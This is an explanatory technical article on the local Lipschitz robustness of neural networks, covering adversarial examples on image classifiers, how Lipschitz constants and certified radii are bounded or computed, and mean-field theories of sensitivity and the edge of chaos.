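# Local Lipschitz robustness of neural networks: why small input changes can cause large output changes, and how training can limit them

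## How sensitivity to small input changes is defined and measured

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses of a photograph, and returns another list, such as one number for each kind of object the photograph might show. The network is locally robust in the Lipschitz sense if a small change to the first list can change the second only by a small, known multiple of that change. The condition is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a German mathematician who used it in the nineteenth century to work out when a differential equation has exactly one solution. Deep networks trained in the ordinary way are often so sensitive that a carefully chosen change to the input, too faint for a person to see, will change their answer.

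In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered to change a network's answer. They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong class, and used an optimisation routine to search for the smallest change that would move the image into that class. They succeeded with every image and every network they tried. AlexNet, an early success of deep learning in computer vision, labelled several of the altered photographs "ostrich".

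"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, in which the effect of a change depended heavily on its direction. One small network misclassified every training image after changes chosen to cause errors, with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as strong, produced an error rate of 0%. Sensitivity is the factor by which a network enlarges a small input change. Worst-case sensitivity, which is for the most harmful direction, can therefore be much higher than average sensitivity, which is for a random direction.

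### Scores, margins and the Lipschitz condition

The simplest deep network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. An activation function then acts on each resulting number separately. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights. In a classifier, the last layer produces one raw score, or logit, per class, and the network's output is the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero.

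A class label jumps as the input crosses the boundary, so the label itself can never vary smoothly. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out, anyone who describes a classifier as Lipschitz is describing its scores. Write F(x) for the vector of scores at input x. The scores satisfy the Lipschitz condition with a number L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

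where the double bars mean length. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. If it is 5, two inputs that lie 0.1 apart have score vectors at most 0.5 apart, wherever in the input space they lie.

The global Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of possible inputs. Most possible images look like static, so this constant may reflect sharp changes in regions that contain no photographs. The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity restricted to inputs within a stated distance of one point. It cannot exceed the global constant and is often much smaller, and it is the relevant measure of whether a small change to a particular image can cause a large change in the output.

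Measuring sensitivity requires choosing a norm to define the length of a change, and the choice affects the result. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a vector. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01 gives a maximum norm of 0.01 but a Euclidean norm of 0.28. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, allow one norm for the input and another for the output.

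The Lipschitz constant of a single linear layer also depends on the choice of norm, because it is the norm of the layer's weight matrix. Under the Euclidean norm this is the spectral norm, which is the matrix's largest singular value and the most it can stretch any vector. Under the maximum norm it is the largest sum of absolute entries in any row, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) sets out. For example, a layer with one output and 784 weights of 0.01 each has a constant of 0.28 under the Euclidean norm and 7.84 under the maximum norm, so it shrinks changes measured in the Euclidean norm but can enlarge those measured in the maximum norm. A Lipschitz constant or a safe distance is therefore close to meaningless unless its norm is stated. Neither norm tracks human perception especially well, since shifting a picture sideways by a pixel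 can be a large change in both. Lengths below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

### The link to derivatives

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, evaluated at the input x. A tiny change δ moves the outputs by about J(x)δ, so the worst-case sensitivity at x is the spectral norm of J(x), which is its largest singular value. Random changes usually have less effect than adversarial ones. J(x) stretches a random direction by a root-mean-square factor equal to the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, divided by the square root of the input dimension. If the input has 784 pixels and one singular value is much larger than the rest, random noise changes the outputs by about 1/28 as much as the worst-case change of the same size.

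The local Lipschitz constant over a ball equals the largest Jacobian norm inside the ball. Along the straight line between two inputs x and x′ in the ball, the scores change no faster at each point than the Jacobian's norm there, so the constant cannot exceed the largest norm. It reaches that norm because a short step in the direction the Jacobian stretches most changes the scores at that rate. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) states the version for the whole input space, using Rademacher's theorem that a Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere.

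"Almost everywhere" needs some care with ReLU, which has a kink at zero. Jordan and Dimakis handle the kinks with a generalised Jacobian, built from the Jacobians at nearby smooth points, and show that the equality still holds for any pair of norms. They also found that ordinary software can compute the wrong slope at a kink. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at zero because it sets the slope of ReLU there to 0. Almost every choice of weights avoids this problem.

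Nearly every network satisfies the Lipschitz condition for some L. Brau and colleagues note that this holds for any feed-forward network built from standard layers, except the attention layers in language models. The size of L is therefore more informative than its existence, but it means little on its own. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten raises L tenfold and leaves every label unchanged. The margins also rise tenfold, which suggests that the useful quantity is the ratio between the margins and L.

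### From a constant to a certified radius

A certified radius is a distance within which the predicted class provably does not change. Its derivation takes only a few lines. Let y be the winning class at x and j any rival. Move the input by δ, and let Δ be the change this makes to the vector of scores. The Lipschitz condition gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. For a given length of Δ, the most damaging arrangement lowers the score of y by some amount a, raises the score of j by the same a, and leaves the other scores alone. The length of Δ is then √(a² + a²), or √2 · a, while the lead of y over j has shrunk by 2a. The lead thus shrinks by at most √2 times the length of Δ, and hence by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. Class y stays in front as long as

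‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L).

*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) derives the same formula by starting from the output. The largest ball around the score vector in which y still has the highest score has radius margin/√2. Dividing that radius by L gives a radius around the input within which y is guaranteed to keep the highest score. With other norms, only the factor √2 changes. In the general theorem in Brau and colleagues, it becomes 2 for the maximum norm and 1 for the sum of absolute entries.

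A network small enough to check by hand shows how much depends on the value of L. Its first layer multiplies the first input by 2 and the second by 0.5, then applies ReLU. The last layer multiplies the first result by 0.5 and the second by 2 to give the scores of two classes. The input (3, 1) becomes (6, 0.5), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the last layer turns it into the scores (3, 1), so class one wins by a margin of 2.

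Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, since each has one direction that it doubles. Together, the two layers can therefore stretch a change by at most 2 × 2 = 4, and with L = 4 the certified radius is 2 / (√2 × 4), or 0.354. But the last layer halves whatever the first layer doubles, and the whole network just applies ReLU to each input. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1, which gives a certified radius of 2/√2, or 1.414. This is the largest radius possible, because the nearest point of the decision boundary, (2, 2), where the scores tie, is also 1.414 from (3, 1). The radius calculated with L = 4 is only a quarter of that distance.

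In this example, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. That happens only if the lead shrinks at the maximum rate L allows all the way to the boundary, and most networks are steepest somewhere else, so their certified radius is smaller than the true distance. A local constant helps, but if L holds only within distance R of the input, the certified radius cannot exceed R, because L does not limit how the output changes farther out.

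Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one picture from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The first is a ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer image classifier with ordinary training. The second is a 1-Lipschitz network, whose design keeps its Lipschitz constant from exceeding 1. The ResNet-56 looks more confident, with a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers, each number moves by about a third of the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can record. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same picture, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of about 0.34. It therefore tolerates a change more than three times as large as the ResNet-56 does, although its margin is about thirty times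 smaller.

A single image chosen for a figure cannot establish how often such a gap occurs. The direction of the comparison is still sound, because the 0.07 comes from an actual path to the boundary, so the true distance is at most 0.07, while 0.24 is a proved minimum. These numbers also give a lower bound on the ResNet-56's sensitivity. A margin cannot fall faster than √2 · L per unit of distance, so near this image L must be at least 10.2 / (√2 × 0.07), or about 103.

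A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. If a network misclassifies an image of a frog as a truck, it will make the same mistake for every input within the certified radius. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

### Upper bounds from layer norms

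Everything so far assumes that L is known. L is hard to compute for a real network, and the available methods differ mainly in what they guarantee. Using an upper bound on L keeps the certificate valid but may make the certified radius smaller than necessary, while using an underestimate may give a radius too large to guarantee robustness.

The oldest method multiplies the layer norms, as in the example above. If one step stretches distances by at most a factor a and the next by at most b, the pair stretches them by at most ab. ReLU never increases a distance, so it contributes a factor of 1. Szegedy and colleagues applied this rule to AlexNet and computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for its five convolutional layers, then 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three layers that follow. Each bound is small, but their product is about 790,000, before counting the network's normalisation layers. Scaman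 and Virmaux computed a bound of 36.2 million for the same architecture with different weights. With that bound, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 0.0000002.

*Parseval Networks* (2017) points out that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth. The upper bound is the product of the layers' constants, so ten layers that can each double the size of a change give a bound of 1,024. The actual constant can stay modest even when the bound grows this way. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

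Scaman and Virmaux explained why the product overestimates the true stretch. It is exact only if each layer's most stretched output direction, after the activation function, lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. There is no reason to expect this alignment at every layer. In an idealised case, where the directions are random and each layer has one dominant singular value, they show that each activation step reduces the true stretch by a factor of about π. Five linear layers have four such steps between them, so in this case the product is roughly a hundred times too large. Their own method, SeqLip, removes part of the overestimate by considering neighbouring layers in pairs.

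They also tested the bounds on networks with only two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With so few inputs, it is feasible to evaluate the Jacobian on a fine grid covering the whole input region and find a value very close to the true Lipschitz constant.

| Linear layers | Product of layer norms | SeqLip bound | Grid search (near the true constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
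| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

From four layers to ten, the true Lipschitz constant nearly triples, while the product grows almost 600-fold. At ten layers, the product is more than a thousand times too large. Its growth with depth is therefore very poor evidence that deep networks are that sensitive. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the product "the trivial bound".

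Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers also multiplies any errors in them. Earlier papers, including Scaman and Virmaux's, listed the constant of the sigmoid activation function as 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that it is 1/4. A bound computed with 1 is still valid, but across ten sigmoid layers it is about a million times larger than one computed with 1/4.

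Underestimating L is worse than overestimating it, because the certified radius is then too large. Software usually finds a spectral norm by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles into the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found serious flaws in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but the auditors found adversarial examples within that radius for an even larger share of the images. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so stopping it early overestimates L, which is the safer error.

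### Exact values and tighter bounds

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is possible in principle. Each hidden neuron in a ReLU network acts as a switch that either passes its value on or blocks it. For any one setting of the switches, the network is linear, and the most it can stretch an input change is the spectral norm of a single matrix. But the number of settings doubles with each added neuron, reaching about a million with 20 neurons. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for two layers, by showing that a solver for it would also solve a known NP-hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can compute the constant exactly in time polynomial in the network's size.

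Jordan and Dimakis built LipMIP, a method that computes the exact local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network for the maximum norm or the sum of absolute values. It represents the on/off state of each ReLU unit as a variable that must equal 0 or 1, then uses a standard mixed-integer programming solver. The running time is exponential in the worst case, though such solvers typically finish much sooner, and stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect LipMIP to handle large image classifiers, but it is useful as a reference for judging faster methods.

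Methods based on semidefinite programming fall between the exact search and the crude product. Semidefinite programming is a kind of optimisation over matrices that computers can solve efficiently at moderate sizes. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced the first of these methods, LipSDP. It uses the fact that the slope of an activation function lies between known limits, which are 0 and 1 for ReLU. If two network inputs produce values that differ by v entering a ReLU neuron and by h leaving it, then h lies between 0 and v, so h(v − h) is never negative. The program assigns a non-negative weight to each neuron's inequality and searches for the weights that prove the smallest possible L.

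The two-layer example shows the principle at work. Let two inputs differ by x in the first coordinate. The first layer turns this into v = 2x, ReLU turns v into h, and the last layer outputs h/2. Give the neuron's inequality a weight of one half, and the algebra closes up:

x² − (h/2)² − ½ · h(2x − h) = (x − h/2)².

The square on the right-hand side and the weighted term on the left are both nonnegative, so (h/2)² is at most x², and the output difference never exceeds the input difference. A weight of 8 does the same for the second coordinate, so the semidefinite program gives L = 1, whereas the product of norms gave 4. The program's bound is smaller because it accounts for the direction in which each layer stretches its input.

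LipSDP's program becomes large because its matrix has to include every neuron in the network. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP's bounds as the tightest available with a polynomial-time guarantee, but says that methods of this type generally scale much worse than the product of norms. Faster variants have narrowed this gap. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments, and EP-LipSDP recasts the problem in terms of eigenvalues without loosening the bound.

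### Bounds for one neighbourhood

All the bounds from LipSDP hold for the whole input space. Local bound propagation gives a bound that holds only in a small box around one input, but is often tighter. It passes the box through the network layer by layer and records the range of values that can reach each neuron. A ReLU is on throughout the box if its range is entirely positive, and off if its range is entirely negative. Each ReLU known to be on or off removes a source of looseness in the bound.

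In the small example, the first layer maps a box extending 0.5 in each direction around the input (3, 1) to the ranges 5 to 7 and 0.25 to 0.75. Both ranges are positive, so both switches are on and the network is linear inside the box, with L = 1. The margin would then give a radius of 1.414, but the analysis covers only the box, so the certified radius is 0.5. This is larger than the 0.354 obtained from the product of norms. Widening the box increases the certified radius until the box includes points where the second input is negative, which makes the state of the second switch uncertain. In large networks, the number of neurons with uncertain states rises quickly as the box grows, and the local bound rises towards the global one.

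Hashemi and colleagues combine the two ideas by using the ranges from bound propagation to narrow the slope limits in a semidefinite program. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) does this at larger scale. As the region shrinks, its upper bounds approach the exact Jacobian norm at the centre, which is the tightest bound any local method could achieve.

### Sampled gradients and attacks

The method that takes the least computation is to compute the Jacobian at some inputs and record the largest norm found. Because the Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm anywhere in the region, sampling points gives only a lower bound, which may be far too low. In the ten-layer network of the table, where grid search found 17.1, the largest value at the data points was 10.04, and simulated annealing, a randomised search, stopped at 5.77. That network has only two inputs, and grid search is infeasible with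 784, let alone with the pixels of a photograph. Some training methods make sampling even less reliable by making the function flat at the sampled points but leaving it steep nearby, an effect known as gradient masking.

Attacks also give only one-sided evidence. A successful attack proves that the safe distance is shorter than the change it used, as with the ResNet-56 above, but a failed attack proves nothing because a better one may succeed. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attacks tried, is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound.

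*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) shows how widely measures of sensitivity can differ. For the convolutional part of AlexNet, the theoretical bound was about a thousand times the largest local value found numerically. That local value was about a thousand times the ratio of output change to input change observed on real images. These figures measure energy, which is length squared, so each gap is a factor of about thirty in distance. Some of the first gap is slack in the bound, and some may be due to steep places that the search missed. The second gap is real, because the differences between natural images seldom point in a network's most sensitive direction. A single figure for a network's sensitivity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these quantities it refers to.

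### Lyapunov exponents and the meaning of "chaotic"

Physicists have a different way of expressing the same growth, and the claim that deep networks are chaotic derives from it. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, treat a network as a system that evolves in time, with the layer number as the clock. Let J be the Jacobian from the input x to layer ℓ. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent at x is

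λ(x) = (1/ℓ) · log(largest singular value of J).

The largest Lyapunov exponent of a network is the average logarithmic growth per layer of a small input difference in the direction that grows most. If it is positive, some small differences grow as they pass through the network, and if it is negative, they all shrink. Each smaller singular value of the network's Jacobian also has an exponent. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) studies the full spectrum of these exponents for classifiers.

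The exponent makes networks of different depth comparable, though for a single network it adds no information beyond the Jacobian norm. Even a small growth per layer can produce high sensitivity in a deep network. The ResNet-56 above must have a worst-case sensitivity of at least about 103 somewhere on the path to its decision boundary. Over 56 layers, a sensitivity of 103 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.083, or average growth of less than 9% per layer.

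In dynamical systems theory, "chaotic" has a stricter meaning. The system applies a rule for an unlimited time, and nearby starting points separate exponentially, so that the largest Lyapunov exponent is positive in the limit of infinite time. The motion must also stay within a bounded region. Repeatedly doubling a number separates neighbours exponentially, but it is not chaotic because the values grow without bound. Under suitable conditions, the multiplicative ergodic theorem guarantees that the limit defining the exponent exists and is the same for almost every starting point, so the exponent is a property of the whole system.

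Lyapunov exponents are classically defined in the limit of infinite time, but a trained network has a finite number of layers, perhaps 56. Storm and colleagues list further differences between networks and classical dynamical systems. The weights change from layer to layer, so the network does not apply the same rule repeatedly. The number of neurons may also change, which changes the dimension of the space in which the system moves. Training also limits how far the largest singular value can grow. At finite depth, the exponent depends on the input as well, so the same network can enlarge small differences at some images and shrink them at others.

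The exponent also depends on the units of the output. Multiplying all the scores of a ten-layer network by 1,000 changes no labels, but it raises the exponent measured at the output by log(1,000)/10, or about 0.69, which is enough to turn a clearly negative value positive. Over infinitely many layers, the effect of a single rescaling would average to zero. For a network of fixed depth, "chaotic" is therefore an analogy for high sensitivity at some inputs. The word is closer to its strict sense when it describes a family of networks of increasing depth, because the exponent then has a limit that can be positive or negative.

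## The view that networks are sensitive before training

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, so any sensitivity it has must come from its architecture and from the spread of those numbers. Theorists have given two main reasons to expect an untrained network to be sensitive. If each layer slightly enlarges a change in its input, many layers in a row can enlarge it a lot, and when an input has thousands of entries, small changes to each can add up.

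### How depth compounds small differences

The theory of depth began with recurrent networks, whose neurons keep sending signals to one another over time. In 1988 the physicists Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers analysed a recurrent network with random connections. According to Pazó (2024) in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, their network passes directly from rest to chaos in the limit of infinite size, and its Lyapunov exponent rises gradually from zero. Pazó showed that the exponent can also jump to a positive value if the activation function is less steep at zero than on either side of it. A recurrent network can be chaotic in the strict sense because it reuses the same connections for as long as it runs, and an activation function such as tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, keeps its activity bounded.

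Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, applied similar mathematics to feed-forward networks, in which a signal passes once through a fixed sequence of layers. Suppose every layer has N neurons and each weight comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²/N. Dividing the variance by N keeps the typical size of a neuron's input the same at any width. In a very wide layer, averages over the neurons hardly vary from one random draw of the weights to the next, so a few averages are enough to describe how a signal travels. Physicists call this kind of description a mean-field theory.

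Its central quantity is the growth factor χ (chi), by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby signals, on average. Let h_j be the value that enters the activation function φ of neuron j, and suppose that a slightly different network input changes it to h_j + u_j. The activation function turns this difference into about φ′(h_j) · u_j, where φ′ is the slope of φ. Neuron i in the next layer then receives the weighted sum

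Σ_j W_ij · φ′(h_j) · u_j.

The neuron's added constant is the same for both signals, so it cancels. Squaring the sum produces products of different weights, which average to zero because the weights are independent and have mean zero. Only the squared terms remain, and the mean square is

(σ²/N) · Σ_j φ′(h_j)² · u_j².

Adding this up over the N neurons of the next layer cancels the 1/N. If the difference u is not concentrated in neurons with unusually steep or flat slopes, the new squared distance is close to χ · ‖u‖², where

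χ = σ² · (average of φ′(h)²).

ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive values and 0 for negative ones. In a random network, about half the values are positive, so the average squared slope is 1/2 and χ = σ²/2.

Since χ applies to squared distances, each layer multiplies distances by √χ. With σ² = 2.5, a ReLU network has χ = 1.25, and distances grow by about 12% per layer. Over 50 layers, a small difference grows by a factor of 1.25²⁵, or about 265. With σ² = 1.6, χ is 0.8, and 50 layers shrink the difference to about 0.4% of its original size. The typical weight in the expanding network is only 25% larger than in the shrinking one. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent for a typical direction is half the logarithm of χ, so it is about 0.11 in the expanding network and −0.11 in the shrinking one.

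The slope of tanh depends on the size of its input, so χ depends on the signal length as well as on σ². Poole and colleagues derived a formula for that length and checked it in simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer. A signal's length usually settled within about four layers, whatever its starting value, while the similarity between two signals took about 20. If χ is below 1, the network is in what Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase, and nearby inputs produce signals that become more similar with each layer. In the chaotic phase, where χ is above 1, even two nearly identical inputs produce signals that end up a definite distance apart. With very strong weights, these signals become perpendicular, as two unrelated random signals would be in a wide layer.

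Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through random tanh networks. Small weights contracted the circle, while large weights turned it into a tangled curve whose curvature grew exponentially with depth. The researchers called this behavior "transient chaos" because a feed-forward network stops after its last layer. They considered it an advantage of deep networks and proved that shallow networks cannot efficiently compute the functions that deep random networks with large weights compute. The growth that separates nearby inputs is therefore also a source of the networks' expressive power.

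In the 50-layer ReLU example, the network with χ = 1.25 is about 70,000 times as sensitive as its counterpart with χ = 0.8, but the two have exactly the same adversarial examples. They differ only in that the first has weights 25% larger. ReLU does not limit the size of a signal, so without added constants, the larger weights only multiply the output by 1.25⁵⁰, which changes no labels. In a tanh network, the length of the signal settles while small differences continue to grow, so nearby inputs receive unrelated scores. The argument from depth is therefore much stronger for activation functions that level off than for ReLU.

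### Why engineers start training near χ = 1

The same growth factor determines whether a deep network can learn. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that as the gradient passes backwards through layers of equal width during training, each layer multiplies its squared size by χ. Over 50 layers, the squared gradient grows about 70,000-fold if χ = 1.25 and shrinks by the same factor if χ = 0.8. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the early layers would change drastically in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

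Schoenholz and colleagues used this to predict how deep a trainable network can be. In the ordered phase, information about how two inputs differ fades over a depth of −1/log χ layers, which is about 4.5 for χ = 0.8. They trained networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that training worked when the depth was not much larger than this scale. The scale becomes infinite at χ = 1, the boundary called the edge of chaos, so very deep networks should be trainable if they start close enough to it. For ReLU networks, χ = 1 when the weight variance is 2/N.

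Choosing weight variances that give χ = 1, as this advice recommends, removes the exponential growth that the argument from depth relies on. A typical small difference between inputs then keeps about its original size through all 50 layers. Exponential sensitivity before training therefore requires particular weight variances as well as depth, and engineers try to avoid most of those variances.

Whether small differences grow or shrink also depends on the activation function. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (Lesser and Chowdhury, 2026) studied networks in which each neuron was randomly assigned either tanh or Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. When tanh dominated, signals and small differences shrank from layer to layer, and when Swish dominated, both grew. For very small inputs, the theory predicts a boundary at a Swish share of 32/35,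 or about 0.91. In networks 500 neurons wide and 20 layers deep, with larger inputs, the measured Lyapunov exponent crossed zero at about 0.83. Smaller inputs moved the crossing to about 0.89, in the direction the theory predicts. At the crossing, χ stayed close to 1 in every layer.

A mixture of ReLU and tanh has no such boundary. Even a small share of tanh neurons makes the signal variance decay with depth, roughly as one over the layer number. Lesser and Chowdhury also trained small networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate Swish share, about 0.83 for MNIST. This result supports starting near the edge of chaos to improve accuracy, but it doesn't show how sensitive the trained networks were.

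Schoenholz and colleagues give a formula for χ that covers only plain layers. Modern networks contain other components that change the calculation, including residual connections and batch normalisation, which they list among the indirect ways of bringing a network near the edge of chaos. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes each such block as taking a step from the current state. If the block's random branch alone would multiply squared differences by χ, the whole block multiplies them by 1 + χ, because it keeps the original difference and the branch adds a part that is on average perpendicular to it.

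Under this rule the growth factor never falls below 1. A branch with χ = 1 doubles the squared difference in every block, so 50 such blocks enlarge distances by a factor of 2²⁵, or about 34 million. Dividing each branch's output by √50 lowers the growth factor to 1.02 per block, and 50 blocks then enlarge distances by a factor of only about 1.6. Farid notes that several methods for stabilising transformers, the networks behind current language models, amount to choosing the size of each branch's contribution. Random residual branches also lengthen the signal itself, so the earlier qualification about scale applies here.

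Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each neuron's values so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of examples. This cancels any change in the overall size of the weights, so an engineer can no longer set χ by choosing σ². For a plain ReLU network and a large batch of dissimilar inputs, the average squared slope is still 1/2, but the normalisation divides it by the variance of the ReLU outputs, which is (1 − 1/π)/2. Each layer therefore multiplies small squared differences by π/(π − 1), or about 1.47, so 50 layers enlarge the differences themselves about 14,000 times. Because the signals keep a constant length, rescaling the scores cannot undo this growth. Among ReLU networks, those with batch normalisation and no residual connections are therefore one of the better cases for the argument from depth.

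Schoenholz and colleagues also studied dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons during training. They found that even a small amount of dropout removes the edge of chaos, because the same input no longer produces the same signal when different neurons are switched off. The difference comes from randomness inside the network, so it is not evidence of sensitivity to the input.

### Average growth and the most sensitive direction

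The growth factor χ is an average over random directions, but an attacker can choose the worst one. For a single layer, χ is the mean of the squared singular values of the layer's Jacobian, while the worst-case sensitivity is the largest singular value. These differ even for a random square matrix whose entries have variance 1/N, which on average preserves the length of a vector. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) uses a standard bound showing that the largest singular value of such a matrix is at most slightly above 2 when N is large. Random matrices do come close to that value, so the layer nearly doubles the length of a difference in the direction it stretches most, while the length of a typical difference stays about the same.

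Fifty such layers do not multiply a difference by 2⁵⁰, because the difference that one layer stretches most is unlikely to come out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux gave the same reason for trained networks. However, χ = 1 does not rule out a sensitive direction somewhere in the input space.

The gap between the average and worst-case effects of an input change becomes much wider at the output, where many numbers are combined into one score. The Jacobian of a single score with respect to d inputs is one row, the gradient, so a random change typically alters the score by only about 1/√d as much as an equally large change along the gradient. This gap exists at any depth, even in a network with a single linear layer.

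### How small changes to many inputs add up

The best-known argument from dimension needs no depth at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with a linear function, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that an attacker may change every input by at most ε. The most effective change raises each input with a positive weight by ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by ε. Every term then pushes the sum the same way, and the total shift is

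ε · m · n,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. The largest change to any one input stays at ε while the shift grows in proportion to n.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, changing every number by 1/255, the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, shifts the output by about 5.9 when all the changes push it in the same direction. If each number instead goes up or down independently at random, with equal probability, and all the weights have the same absolute value, the contributions largely cancel and the typical shift is about 0.015.

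Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to deep networks being too linear, whereas earlier researchers had often blamed extreme non-linearity. Designers make ReLU networks almost linear over large regions so that they are easy to train, and tune even sigmoid networks to stay mostly in their near-linear range. If a network is close to linear around an image, its gradient plays the role of the weights, and an attacker can move each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. This fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it caused many kinds of model to make errors, and took this as evidence for their explanation.

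*Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a 2024 textbook, covers a linear classifier that outputs the sign of w · x. The shortest change to x that reaches the decision boundary is along w and has length |w · x|/‖w‖. This equals the length of x multiplied by the absolute cosine of the angle between w and x. If w points in a random direction in d dimensions and d is large, w is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to x. The typical size of the cosine is 1/√d, so the typical distance to the boundary is ‖x‖/√d.

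For the 150,528 numbers of the photograph, √d is about 388, so a change of about 1/388, or 0.26%, of the input's length is typically enough to reach the boundary. Going any further in the same direction flips the sign. For half of all random linear functions, less than 0.17% is enough, and for 95%, less than about 0.5%. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1 and have a root-mean-square value of 0.5, a change of 0.26% spread evenly over the image moves each number by about 0.0013, which is a third of the smallest brightness step in the image file.

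### Why random noise of the same size rarely matters

Random noise of the same length almost never flips the sign. Only the part of the noise along w affects the output, because the rest moves the image parallel to the boundary. In 150,528 dimensions, the part along w is typically 1/388 of the noise's length. A random linear boundary through the origin separates two points with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Noise with 0.26% of the image's length turns the image by about 0.15 degrees, so it flips the sign in roughly one case in 1,200. The noise must be as long as the image to flip the sign in one case in four.

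Trained networks show the same contrast. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial examples for about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes to each of these images, each no longer than a set multiple of the smallest adversarial change they had found. When the limit was twice the length of that change, at least one random change caused an error for 0.17% of the images. This share rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times.

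They ran a similar test on two standard ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG19, whose inputs are 224 by 224 colour images. Random changes up to ten times as long as the adversarial ones caused errors on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images. The drop from 41% is consistent with the argument from dimension, since these inputs have 49 times as many entries, but the networks and tasks also differ.

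If the decision boundary were flat, 2,000 random changes at ten times the adversarial length should cross it for fewer than one in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs each. Sutton and colleagues measured 41%, so the boundaries around many of these images are curved, the attack missed closer adversarial examples, or both. The linear argument explains why random tests miss most of a network's worst-case sensitivity, but it does not accurately predict the error rates of trained networks.

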